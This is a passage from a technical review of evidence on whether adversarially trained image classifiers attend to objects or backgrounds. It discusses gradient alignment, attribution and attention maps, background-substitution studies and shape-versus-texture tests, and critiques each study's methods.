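where δ is the angle between the image and the weights. The gradient of the total with respect to the image is z itself, so the same expression measures how well the gradient lines up with the image. Etmann and colleagues call it the alignment. For a linear classifier, robustness and alignment are one quantity, and a classifier is most robust at x when its gradient is a scaled copy of x.

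Networks complicate this in two ways. They have bias terms, which are constants added inside each layer, and they are only linear piece by piece. For a network with the usual activation functions, Etmann and colleagues prove a weaker statement:

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

Here g is the gradient of the difference between the winning score and its nearest rival, β is the part of that difference that comes from the biases, and ρ̃ is the robustness the network would have if it stayed linear up to the boundary. High robustness requires high alignment if the β term is small, but if the term is large, a network can be robust even when its gradient looks nothing like the image. Because this is an upper bound, high alignment doesn't guarantee robustness.

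To test the idea, Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven strengths of a penalty on large gradients. The penalty makes a network more robust, but it isn't adversarial training. The networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment, and the alignment term grew from less than 55% of the bound to almost 85%. Within any one network, though, robustness and alignment had no visible correlation across photographs. On handwritten digits, the correlation within a network was strong, but median alignment stopped rising once the networks were robust enough. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet being a harder problem, which forces a network to be less linear. So the theory explains the trend across networks fairly well, but is little help in predicting whether a map will look like the object in a particular photograph.

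### From the image to the object

Even a perfect alignment is alignment with x, and x is the whole photograph. Suppose a dark bird stands against a bright sky, in an image with only four values: 0.3 and 0.3 on the bird, 0.6 and 0.6 on the sky. The formula gives the robustness of three linear classifiers:

| Weights on the bird | Weights on the sky | Robustness at this image |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.42 |
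| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.85 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0.95 |

The classifier that uses only the bird is the least robust. The last one is perfectly aligned with the image, so no linear classifier without a bias can do better, and two thirds of its gradient lies on the sky. (Robustness in this sense only means that the label is hard to change. The label may still be wrong.)

Etmann and colleagues point out that the alignment also depends on how the pixel values are encoded. Many pipelines subtract the mean from every image before feeding it to the network. If we subtract 0.45 from each value here and give the last classifier a bias of 2.7 to compensate, its decisions and robustness stay exactly the same, but its alignment falls from 0.95 to 0.09. The theory gives a reason for robust models to have gradients with visible structure, but it doesn't explain why that structure would be on the object.

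*Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021), which restates this bound, describes a stricter kind of robustness that would close the gap. If a network had it, an attacker could change the label only by altering the object's pixels, so the network would rely on the object by definition. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't require this, since it lets the attacker alter background pixels as much as the object's.

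Two controlled experiments address the question more directly. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used images made of two blocks, one with a handwritten digit and the other with a plain square that didn't help identify the digit. The gradients of standard networks consistently highlighted both blocks, while those of networks trained adversarially under ℓ2 highlighted the digit and suppressed the square. The authors checked this by eye and with a numerical score. When the digit was always in the top block, the standard networks' gradients no longer highlighted the square. This suggests that the stray gradient in the first version marked places where a digit could have appeared in another image.

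*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) added a letter "A" to images of digits as a distraction, put noise on either the digit or the letter, and measured how well a ResNet-18 withstood each. The standard network already withstood noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and this gap was much larger for the robust network. Because the experiment altered the images instead of only mapping them, it is evidence of what the networks rely on, and it agrees with the maps from the two-block images.

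Both results favour the view that adversarial training draws a network to the object, but neither the square nor the letter carried any information about the label. Real backgrounds are useful for predicting the label because branches appear with birds and water with ships. A network therefore loses accuracy by ignoring them. The experiments show that a robust network ignores useless regions more completely than a standard one. Tests on photographs are needed to show whether it also ignores useful ones.

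### Twelve hundred hand-drawn masks

Santos and colleagues ran the most direct test of this on photographs. They used three convolutional architectures: PreActResNet-18, ResNet-34 and GoogLeNet. They trained each in two ordinary ways, with the optimisers Adam and stochastic gradient descent, and in two adversarial ways, with PGD and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which attacks in a single step. The comparison of foreground and background is between Adam and PGD. On STL-10, the dataset they drew masks for, the networks had these accuracies:

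| Architecture | Adam, unaltered images | PGD, unaltered images | Adam, under FGSM | PGD, under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 82.6% | 71.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 86.4% | 72.1% | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 85.7% | 80.3% | 2.9% | 37.0% |

FGSM is a weak attack, so the last column probably makes the robust models look better than they are. The training budget is listed as 0.13, with no scale given. It is most likely the usual 8/255, which becomes about 0.13 when pixel values are divided by their standard deviation.

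They split the 1,200 masked photographs into three equal groups by the model's confidence in its answer (below 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.9 or above) and computed maps with six attribution methods. Three were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The others were input × gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value; guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive contributions as it works back through the network; and guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

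The ratio of mean attribution on the object to mean attribution off it was higher for the PGD models than for the Adam models under five of the six methods, all except guided backpropagation. For the PGD models, the ratio also rose with confidence under the same five methods, and the rise was statistically significant for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and input × gradient. Santos and colleagues plot the ratios as box plots and print no medians, so only the direction of the effect is clear, not its size.

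Their significance tests were one-tailed t-tests, which look for a difference in only one direction and reach significance more easily than two-tailed ones. Each group had hundreds of photographs, so chance variation between photographs is unlikely to explain the result. But they list only one trained network for each combination of architecture, dataset and training method, and a test across photographs can't show whether a second training run would give the same ratio. It is somewhat reassuring that the results for all three architectures point the same way.

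For four of the photographs, they also plotted the full distribution of integrated gradients. The two kinds of training differed most on the background, where attribution was lower in the robust network. The robust network's higher ratio may mean that it stopped using the background, or the standard network's gradient may carry noise across the whole picture, which would add about the same amount to the object and background means and pull their ratio towards 1. For example, if meaningful attribution averages 0.02 on the object and 0.005 off it, the ratio is 4. Adding noise of 0.02 everywhere lowers the ratio to 1.6, even though the network's use of the background is the same. The static in the early pictures makes noise a serious possibility.

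Santos and colleagues judge the attribution methods by a somewhat circular criterion. They treat a method as reliable if its ratio rises with the model's confidence, on the grounds that a model should be confident when it is relying on the object. They therefore accept the three methods with a significant rise and reject Grad-CAM and the two guided methods. But a network can be very confident about a ship because of the water. If that happens often, the criterion rejects the methods that would reveal it. The finding that five of six methods agree is better to rely on because it doesn't depend on this criterion.

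To explain their result, Santos and colleagues guess that robust networks learn where an object's boundary lies from the usual difference in texture between object and background. They link this to Zhang and Zhu's report that robust networks depend more on shape. They didn't test the guess, and a mean over the whole object can't test it, because the mean is the same whether the attribution is on the outline or in the middle. A test could compare animals that blend into their surroundings with animals that stand out. If the guess is right, the robust models' advantage should be smaller for the camouflaged animals. Santos and colleagues also acknowledge that their result may contradict that of Moayeri and colleagues, whose statistics they question.

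The same paper also measured agreement between networks. It ranked the pixels in each photograph by attribution and computed how well the rankings from two networks matched. On STL-10, CIFAR-10 and RIVAL10, rankings from the PGD and FGSM models matched each other better than those from the two standard models did. Robust models with different architectures also agreed strongly, while robust and standard models agreed only weakly. In the hidden layers, the robust models already agreed in the first block, whereas the standard models reached similar agreement only near the end. Adversarial training thus changes the maps in a consistent way, from early in the network. But the agreement could come from anything the photographs have in common, including the position of most objects near the middle.

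Santos and colleagues try to explain the agreement by using Etmann and colleagues' formula to argue that two equally robust linear classifiers must have nearly the same gradient. The argument holds only if the classifiers are equally robust at every possible image. At the four-value image above, a classifier that uses only the third value and one that uses only the fourth both have a robustness of 0.6, but their gradients share no nonzero entries. The table shows only similar average accuracies, which is a much weaker condition than equal robustness at every image.

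Work on object localisation also supports the regional claim. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) trained networks adversarially with a small budget, which gave them little robustness but kept their accuracy close to that of standard networks. They did better at weakly supervised localisation, in which a network that has learned only from labels must locate the object. If that result holds up, networks can produce better maps without losing the ten or more points of accuracy that two of the networks in the table lost. Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, also reports that robust ResNets concentrate on distinctive regions of the image, but he compares maps by eye and uses no object masks, so his study adds little to that of Santos and colleagues.

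### Attention in robust transformers

The photographs above all went through convolutional networks. For transformers, the best-known evidence comes from *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022), which compares standard and robust versions of two small models, DeiT-S and XCiT-S. DeiT-S is an ordinary vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. XCiT-S adds convolutions, and in most of its layers attention works between feature channels instead of between patches. The robust versions were trained on adversarial perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255 (an ℓ∞ limit).

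Croce and Hein plotted the class token's attention map for each of the six heads in the last layer of DeiT-S. The standard model's maps were mostly sparse and looked much alike. The robust model's maps highlighted the object, with different heads attending to different parts of it and sometimes to other objects in the scene. They note that these maps resemble those of DINO, a transformer trained without labels, so adversarial training is only one way to get this result.

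XCiT-S computes attention between channels, so it has no attention map over the image and has to be visualized another way. Each patch still has a key, the list of numbers that other tokens are compared with in an attention layer, and earlier work found that keys tend to be larger in the salient parts of an image. In the standard model, large keys appeared on meaningful features but also at random positions. The random ones were absent in the robust model. Across three photographs of dogs, a given head highlighted similar features of each dog.

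These findings rest on example images. Croce and Hein measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 images, but they didn't compute how much of the attention fell inside an object mask for either kind of model. The claim that robust attention is more object-centred therefore has about as much support as the claim about gradients had in 2018.

*Towards Robust Vision Transformers*, a 2026 paper, similarly reports that the class attention maps of adversarially trained transformers highlight the semantic components of objects, though its abstract gives no score for this. The paper also finds that, in early layers, these transformers rely more on relations across the whole image than on relations between neighbouring patches. This makes the attention maps harder to interpret, because by the last layer a token over the bird's wing may contain a lot of information about the sky.

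Some evidence from transformers points the other way. *Rect-ViT* reports that some tokens unrelated to the target stay active on attacked images even during adversarial training, and that the model picks up non-robust features from them. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* found that CLIP's first-layer attention moved towards blank background after adversarial fine-tuning. The CLIP result doesn't directly contradict Croce and Hein, whose DeiT maps come from the last layer of a model trained on labels.

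Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, did quantify attention, but what they call adversarial fine-tuning is training on blurred or noisy images, with no attacker involved. They measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is zero when all the weight is on one token and highest when the weight is spread evenly. Entropy measures how concentrated the attention is but not where it falls, so a head with all its weight on one patch of sky scores the same as a head with all its weight on one patch of a bird's beak.

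Croce and Hein's most telling pictures map where a small attack does the most damage. They placed a square of 16 by 16 pixels at each of 365 positions on a photograph, ran 100 steps of an attack that could change only the pixels inside the square, and mapped how high the loss went. For the robust DeiT-S, XCiT-S and ResNet-50, the loss rose most where the square covered features specific to the class, so the map looked like a saliency map of the object. The standard networks' maps did not. Because the attack changes the image and records the effect on the output, it gives evidence of what a network relies on, which an attention map does not. However, they show the maps for only a few photographs and scale each one separately, so the maps show where a robust network is most vulnerable but not how much less vulnerable it is in the background. Repeating the test on all 1,200 of the masked STL-10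 photographs would measure that difference for squares of this size, though it would take more than 40 million attack steps per network.

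## The case that adversarial training makes a network lean on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared robust and standard networks by adding random noise to the object or the background. They found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to the background relative to the object. This surprised them, because other researchers had linked reliance on backgrounds to weakness under attack, which suggested that a network that withstands attacks might use backgrounds less.

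### Noise and grey backgrounds

They used their RIVAL10 photographs and scored each network by relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), which is higher when noise on the object lowers accuracy more, relative to noise on the background.

The main comparison included two robust networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Two more, trained with a budget of 1, appeared only in a side experiment. As a group, the robust ResNets had the lowest RFS, well below the standard ResNets. The next lowest was SimCLR, a ResNet-50 trained without labels to match altered copies of the same image. Moayeri and colleagues plot the RFS values but don't print them, so the ranking is easier to cite than the size of the differences.

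The claim is only that robust ResNets depend more on the background, relative to the object, than standard ResNets do. A low RFS doesn't mean that a network depends more on the background than on the object. Across the study, networks lost more accuracy on average from noise on the object than from noise on the background.

Even at the weakest level, noise covering half of a 224 by 224 photograph has an ℓ2 size of about 32, more than ten times the budget used to train the robust networks. The experiment is therefore more a test of what happens when a region becomes hard to read than of resistance to small perturbations.

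The grainy texture of the noise should mislead mostly standard networks, since Zhang and Zhu found that robust ones depend less on texture. If so, the noise would make standard networks look more reliant on the background than they are, and the true difference between standard and robust networks would be larger than the measured one.

Moayeri and colleagues also painted every background mid-grey. The robust ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, which agrees with the noise test. Again, the paper gives the values only in a chart. When the researchers trained a new final layer on the greyed photographs, only the transformers regained high accuracy. This result doesn't count against adversarial training specifically, because the standard ResNets also failed to regain it.

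### A ceiling on the score

Moayeri and colleagues argue that their networks' high accuracy on clean photographs essentially controls for classification ability, but the networks still differ considerably in accuracy. On about 5,300 test photographs, the standard ResNet-50 reached 99.1%, or roughly 48 mistakes, and the robust one reached 93.8%, or roughly 328.

These extra mistakes can lower the RFS of a network that ignores the background completely. The score's denominator assumes that accuracy with a noisy background could reach 100%, but in practice a network will rarely do better with a noisy background than with a clean photograph. Suppose that both ResNet-50s ignored the background, and that noise on the object brought the mean of the two accuracies to 0.80 for each:

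| Network | Accuracy, noise on background | Accuracy, noise on object | Gap | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.991 | 0.609 | 0.382 | 0.96 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.938 | 0.662 | 0.276 | 0.69 |

The robust network would look much more reliant on the background, although neither network used it at all.

Two observations suggest that this ceiling isn't the whole explanation. First, the ceiling disappears once mean accuracy falls below about 0.47, which probably happens at the strongest noise levels, yet Moayeri and colleagues report that the RFS of ResNets stays mostly stable as the noise grows. Second, SimCLR is a useful control because it has the same architecture as the robust ResNet-50 and almost the same clean accuracy (93.9%). Its RFS was low, but higher than that of the robust networks. The ranking stayed the same when Moayeri and colleagues compared only networks about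 the size of ResNet-50.

### Twenty robust networks

In September 2022, Moayeri and colleagues published a larger comparison in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They tested twenty robust ImageNet networks, covering ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 at five budgets under each of two norms, along with a standard ImageNet version of each architecture.

The budgets for the two norms pair off conveniently. A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 classified 62.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and one trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels out of 255 classified 63.9%. The standard network reached 75.8%. If low accuracy alone made a network look reliant on the background, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks should have looked about equally reliant, but they didn't:

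| Test | Sign of greater reliance on the background | ℓ2 networks | ℓ∞ networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Larger background gap than the standard network | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Larger loss when the scene doesn't match the bird | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | RFS falls as the budget grows | Yes | Yes |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Relative core sensitivity falls as the budget grows | Yes | No |

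Moayeri and colleagues also report the background gap, the accuracy lost when the background no longer fits the label, as a share of accuracy on same-class backgrounds. The loss was 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget, 5. They don't give this percentage for any ℓ∞ network, and the even split in the table suggests that ℓ∞ training has no consistent effect on the absolute gap.

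Xiao and colleagues' experiment shows roughly how much such figures vary for reasons unrelated to robustness. Their standard ResNet-50, also trained on ImageNet, had a relative gap of 7.3%. The two results for standard networks differ by 2.4 percentage points, while the strongest ℓ2 training increased the gap by 9.2 points.

The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence about the networks' original task than the ImageNet-9 result, because it depends on a new final layer, whereas ImageNet-9 uses the networks' own ImageNet predictions.

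The Salient ImageNet-1M result deserves more weight for the ℓ2 networks than for the ℓ∞ ones. The dataset's masks come from an ℓ2-trained network and may raise the scores of similar networks, yet the ℓ2 networks scored lower. The ceiling described above can't easily explain their lower scores, because the ℓ∞ networks were about as inaccurate on clean photographs but showed no similar drop.

Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests on 21 more networks, 15 of them robust. Ten of the robust networks were wide ResNet-50s, one for each of the same ten combinations of norm and budget. The other five were ℓ2-trained versions of MobileNet, DenseNet, ResNeXt, ShuffleNet and VGG, all of them convolutional. The results broadly confirmed the pattern. The wide ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget had an absolute background gap 50% larger than that of its standard counterpart. However, some of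 the ℓ∞-trained wide ResNets seemed to rely on the background less than the standard one did, which Moayeri and colleagues' theory doesn't explain.

### Household objects in unusual places

All the tests above involve noise or pasted backgrounds. To test networks on ordinary photographs, Moayeri and colleagues used ObjectNet, which shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Paid workers took its photographs of common objects in their own homes, varying the viewpoint and the position of the objects. Because a robust network does worse on ImageNet, it would be expected to do worse on ObjectNet too, so they looked at the ratio of the two accuracies.

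The ratio was lower for robust networks than for standard ones. On ImageNet-C, which degrades whole photographs with noise, blur and similar corruptions, the corresponding ratio was roughly the same for every network. The researchers concluded that robust networks have particular trouble when an object appears without its usual background.

ImageNet-C is a good control for general fragility, but ObjectNet is a weaker test of reliance on the background because it also varies the object's orientation and the camera angle. Moayeri and colleagues treat these changes as affecting only spurious features, but a chair lying on its side, photographed from above, has a different outline from the chairs in ImageNet. A network that relies heavily on shape could misclassify that photograph even if it made little use of the background. Since adversarial training seems to increase reliance on shape, part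 of the lower ratio may come from the rotated objects.

The choice of classes might also matter. If adversarial training reduces accuracy more on household objects than on the animals that make up much of ImageNet, a ratio that divides by accuracy on all 1,000 classes would fall for that reason alone. Restricting the comparison to the 113 shared classes would rule this out.

### Why using the background might help against attacks

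Adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its answer under attack, so it should encourage the network to use any feature that helps, wherever in the image that feature lies. Moayeri and colleagues added a spurious feature to CIFAR-10 to test whether such a feature can help. They made most images from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener, adding 0.25 to the red or green channel on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they trained ResNet-18s without adversarial training and attacked them on test images with the same tints.

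The network was more accurate when the tint matched the class more reliably, with or without an attack, but the benefit was up to four times as large under attack. A likely reason is that the tint is hard to remove. An attacker who can change each value by 8 levels out of 255, a common limit, can undo only about an eighth of a shift of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the images' brightness instead of their colour gave a similar result.

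The tint covers the object as well as its surroundings, so it isn't strictly a background. To test actual backgrounds, Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on ImageNet-9 images with backgrounds from either the correct class or a random one, and tested each network on images of the same kind. Correct-class backgrounds improved every network's accuracy, and in nearly all cases they helped more under attack than without one. This is a plausible explanation for why adversarial training would make a network rely on backgrounds, at least when the same backgrounds accompany the same objects at test time. Their analysis of a linear model predicts that the effect depends on the norm used to limit the attack.

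Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, had already found signs that backgrounds matter more under attack. They found that robust networks are much weaker on some classes than on others, with cats the weakest class in CIFAR-10. The cat test images that a robust network still recognised most confidently under attack had plain white backgrounds.

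They then gave all 1,000 cats in the test set a white background. The network had trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's answers to an image and to its attacked copy. The attack was a strengthened version of PGD with 20 steps. The table shows how many of the cats the network assigned to three of the ten classes:

| Label given | Original, no attack | White background, no attack | Original, attacked | White background, attacked |
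|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 710 | 742 | 262 | 403 |
| Dog | 88 | 59 | 254 | 136 |
| Airplane | 18 | 39 | 34 | 76 |

Accuracy under attack rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, compared with 71.0% to 74.2% without an attack. Most of the gain came from cats the network had previously classified as dogs. The number of cats classified as airplanes more than doubled, which suggests the network associates a bright, empty background with airplanes.

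Painting the background white also restricts the attacker, so the 14-point jump doesn't measure only how much the robust network leaned on the original backgrounds. Pixel values can't go above 255, so an attacker can only darken a white pixel, whereas most pixels in an ordinary background can be made lighter or darker. A mid-grey background would let the attacker change pixels by the full amount in either direction. Tian and colleagues also report no results for a standard network, so the experiment shows that backgrounds affect a robust network's answers under attack, but not that adversarial training caused this.

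In another experiment, they put coloured backgrounds behind handwritten digits, so that some digits shared a colour. The colours barely affected the accuracy of networks with ordinary training. Under attack, a robust network mostly confused digits that shared a background. The perturbation budget was 0.5 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, large enough to turn a white stroke and a black background the same grey. This left so little of the digit's shape safe from the attacker that the network had an unusually strong incentive to use the colour. A normal budget would probably produce a weaker effect.

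### New backgrounds from an image generator

Pasted backgrounds often look wrong at the edges or make no sense as scenes. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) instead generated backgrounds with a diffusion model, which produces images from text by gradually removing noise. For each photograph, one network outlined the object and another wrote a caption. The diffusion model then kept the object and filled in everything else from a text prompt, which could be the class name, the caption, or a request for a particular colour or texture. They applied this method to 5,505 ImageNet photographs from 582 classes.

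They also made adversarial backgrounds for 1,000 of the photographs. Over 30 rounds, they adjusted the prompt's numerical representation and the partly generated image, each time in the direction that increased the error of a standard ResNet-50. The object stayed the same, but the background could change without limit, rather than only by small changes to its pixels.

The average accuracy of seven standard networks, four of them transformers, shows how hard each kind of background was:

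| Background | Average accuracy of standard networks |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.3% |
| From the class name | 95.8% |
| From the caption | 92.1% |
| Colour (the hardest of four prompts) | 85.2% |
| Texture (the hardest of four prompts) | 80.2% |
| Adversarial (1,000 photographs) | 21.7% |

Malik and colleagues ran the same tests on robust ResNets trained with a range of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. The robust networks lost significant accuracy on the ordinary generated backgrounds, but on the adversarial backgrounds, those trained with larger budgets did better. The researchers conclude that the networks' protection against adversarial changes doesn't carry over to other changes of background.

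That conclusion is weaker than the claim that adversarial training makes a network rely more on the background. Standard networks also lost accuracy on the new backgrounds, so a drop among robust networks shows only that adversarial training failed to prevent the problem. To show that it made the problem worse, we would have to compare the drops in accuracy of the two kinds of network. This comparison is complicated because Malik and colleagues started from images that a group of standard networks classified correctly. The standard networks therefore started with an accuracy near 100%, an advantage the robust networks didn't have.

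The gains on adversarial backgrounds are also ambiguous. The attack targeted a standard ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell to 2%. Other standard networks scored between 14% and 32%, which shows that the backgrounds work less well on networks they weren't designed for. A robust network differs from the target in many of its features, and the difference probably grows with the training budget, so it could resist these backgrounds while still relying heavily on ordinary ones. A fairer test would use backgrounds designed against each robust network separately.

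### How far the larger comparison answers Santos and colleagues

Santos and colleagues, whose attribution-map results favoured robust networks, question the RIVAL10 study's statistics. The study's main weaknesses are that it gave no estimates of uncertainty and tested few robust networks. It tested four in all, only two of which appear in its main figures, and all four were trained with the ℓ2 norm.

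Random variation between photographs is probably the smaller problem. With about 5,300 test photographs, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction, and ten draws of noise per photograph help a little. Variation between networks matters more, because training the same architecture again from a different random start could give a different RFS. More photographs don't reduce this uncertainty. (It affects the work of Santos and colleagues as well.)

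The follow-up by Moayeri and colleagues largely resolves the concern about the number of networks tested. With the additional architectures, it covers 35 robust networks, and the ℓ2 result holds on different datasets with different ways of changing the background. One or two unlucky training runs are unlikely to explain all of this.

The larger comparison also has no error bars or repeated training runs, so it doesn't resolve the uncertainty. If adversarial training had no effect and each ℓ2 comparison were an independent coin toss, at least nine of the ten ℓ2 networks would have a larger background gap about 1% of the time. But the comparisons aren't independent, because the five ℓ2 ResNet-50s are all compared with the same standard ResNet-50. If that network happened to have an unusually small gap, all five could exceed it by chance. The gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds are better evidence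 because they grew almost steadily with the training budget, and chance variation in the standard network can't produce a trend among the robust ones.

The count of nine also treats small and large differences alike. ImageNet-9 has 4,050 photographs in each version, so when accuracy is near 80%, a background gap has an uncertainty of about ±1.7 points. The difference between 18.9% and 9.7% is well outside that range. But a network with a small budget may have a gap only a fraction of a point larger than the standard network's, which is very weak evidence.

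Moayeri and colleagues took their robust networks from a single public collection, and Malik and colleagues drew on the same one. Its creators trained every network the same way, with 90 passes through ImageNet and three attack steps for each batch of images. *ObjectCompose* therefore adds new backgrounds to the evidence but few, if any, new networks, and a peculiarity of that training procedure would affect both studies.

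### Transformers, augmentation and training data

All the robust networks in these studies are convolutional, and transformers may not behave the same way. In the RIVAL10 study, the RFS of standard transformers rose as the noise became stronger, while that of ResNets hardly changed. The transformers' features also kept enough information about the object to classify greyed photographs well. Transformers therefore differ from ResNets even before adversarial training, and Croce and Hein's attention maps don't show how that training affects their reliance on the background.

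More recent work on backgrounds provides only indirect evidence. In their 2025 benchmark, Fatima and colleagues cite the finding that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features, but they tested no adversarially trained networks, so their work isn't a replication. They did test whether another change in training can have a similar effect, using a second ResNet-50 trained with heavy augmentation, so its training images were distorted, partly erased or blended with one another.

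Augmentation made the network more accurate overall, but also more dependent on a suitable background. When an object was in the centre and covered a quarter of the image, replacing its background with a random one reduced the plain ResNet-50's accuracy by 29% and the augmented one's by 38%. With the object in a corner, the losses were 27% and 47%. There is a similar hint in the RIVAL10 study, where DeiTs, transformers trained on ImageNet alone with heavy augmentation, had a much lower RFS than ViTs, which were trained on a larger set of images. So adversarial training may be one of several ways of altering the training images that make a network rely more on the background.

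The original training images affect a network's reliance on the background at least as much as adversarial training does. Fatima and colleagues cite *Spuriosity Rankings*, a 2023 paper by Moayeri and others, for the finding that training data influences reliance on spurious features more than the training method does. The results on ImageNet-9 fit this. The strongest ℓ2 adversarial training roughly doubled a ResNet-50's relative background gap, while Xiao and colleagues more than doubled the absolute gap just by training on a narrower set of photographs.

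## The case that adversarial training changes the kind of feature, not its place

A network can recognise a bird by the fine texture of its feathers or by its outline, and it can also use the texture or shape of the leaves behind the bird. Adversarial training could therefore change the kind of feature a network detects without changing where in the photograph it detects it. Some evidence suggests that the training shifts a network from fine texture to outlines, smooth regions and colour, whether these lie on the object or around it.

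Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, came close to showing this with maps. They trained AlexNet and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with and without a mild single-step attack, and drew guided-backpropagation maps. In their examples, both ResNet-50s picked out the main object, but the robust one didn't respond to fine texture such as an insect's wing or a dog's hair. However, other researchers have reported that guided backpropagation depends very little on a network's weights. If so, the two maps may highlight the same object simply because of the method. (Itazuri and colleagues looked for this problem and could not confirm it.)

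### Removing texture, then removing shape

Zhang and Zhu tested the idea with altered photographs as well as maps. They trained eleven ResNet-18s on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and Caltech-256 (about 30,000 photographs in 257 categories). Nine were robust networks, trained against attacks of different types and strengths, and one was a standard network. The last was an "underfit" network, which they trained on unaltered images but left about as inaccurate as some of the robust ones, to show how low accuracy alone affects the results.

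Their maps use SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 100 copies of a photograph, each with different random noise added, to make the map less noisy. The robust networks' maps were sparse and followed the contours of objects, while the standard networks' maps were noisier. This was true even for photographs with most of the texture removed. But following contours doesn't show that a network relies on the object rather than the background, because a contour is where the two meet, and a branch in the background has contours too. Zhang and Zhu also judged the maps by eye, without object masks. The result depended on the attack. When they trained a network against slight warping of the image instead of changes to pixel values, its maps didn't resemble those of the robust networks.

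They then altered the test photographs in three ways. Stylising repaints a photograph in the style of a random painting, which replaces the textures but keeps the large shapes. Saturation pushes every pixel value v (from 0 to 1) towards black or white:

$$v' = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

At level p = 2, nothing changes. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at level 8 and 0.998 at level 1,024, where almost all shading is gone but the borders between light and dark areas remain. Patch-shuffling, by contrast, cuts the photograph into a grid and rearranges the pieces, which keeps local texture but destroys shape.

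The table gives results for Caltech-256, counting only photographs that each network had classified correctly before the change. The robust networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets of 1 and 8 levels out of 255:

| Change to the photograph | Standard | Underfit | Robust, budget 1 | Robust, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised | 16.8% | 9.8% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| Saturated, level 1,024 | 20.0% | 23.1% | 34.8% | 51.9% |
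| Shuffled, 2 × 2 | 84.8% | 75.6% | 78.1% | 58.1% |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 | 51.5% | 33.4% | 35.0% | 20.1% |
| Shuffled, 8 × 8 | 10.8% | 6.0% | 8.4% | 7.7% |

Saturation gives the strongest evidence for a shift away from texture, because the underfit network did about as badly as the standard one while the robust networks did much better. Their advantage on stylised photographs is only a few points here, though it was larger on Tiny ImageNet (18.8% for the network with a budget of 8, against 7.3% for the standard network). The shuffling results are harder to interpret because the underfit network also did worse than the standard one. In the 4 × 4 grid, it scored 18 points below the standard network and the network with a budget of 8 scored 31 points below, so more than half of the robust network's deficit could come from general weakness rather than greater reliance on shape.

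All three changes affect the whole photograph. A network that recognised birds by the shape of a branch would do well on saturated images and badly on shuffled ones, just like a network that used the shape of the bird. The tests are good evidence about the kind of feature a network uses, but they don't show whether that feature is on the object or in the background.

### When shape and texture disagree

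A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Chen and colleagues used 1,200 such images from a published set, covering 16 broad classes. For each network, they counted only the images it assigned to one of the two conflicting classes, which left between 669 and 877 images. On average, their three standard networks chose the shape's class for 25% of these images, and their three robust networks did so for 67%.

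They also tested robust networks on stylised photographs, black-and-white versions and silhouettes. The robust network did better in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was GoogLeNet on stylised photographs (12.5% against 13.7%), although the paper describes the advantage as consistent. Silhouettes come closest to a test of the object alone, and the robust ResNet-50 recognised 22.3% of them, compared with 4.0% for the standard one. So a robust network can make better use of an object's bare shape, but it may still use the background when there is one.

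Gavrikov repeated the cue-conflict test on publicly available networks with a wider range of architectures and both norms. The scores appear to be shares of all the images, including those that a network assigned to neither class, which would explain why they are lower than those of Chen and colleagues:

| Network | Standard | Robust, ℓ2 budget 3 | Robust, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.6% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
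| ResNet-50 | 17.4% | 44.0% | 43.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 18.3% | 43.3% | 44.9% |
| XCiT-S (transformer) | 25.6% | not tested | 46.8% |

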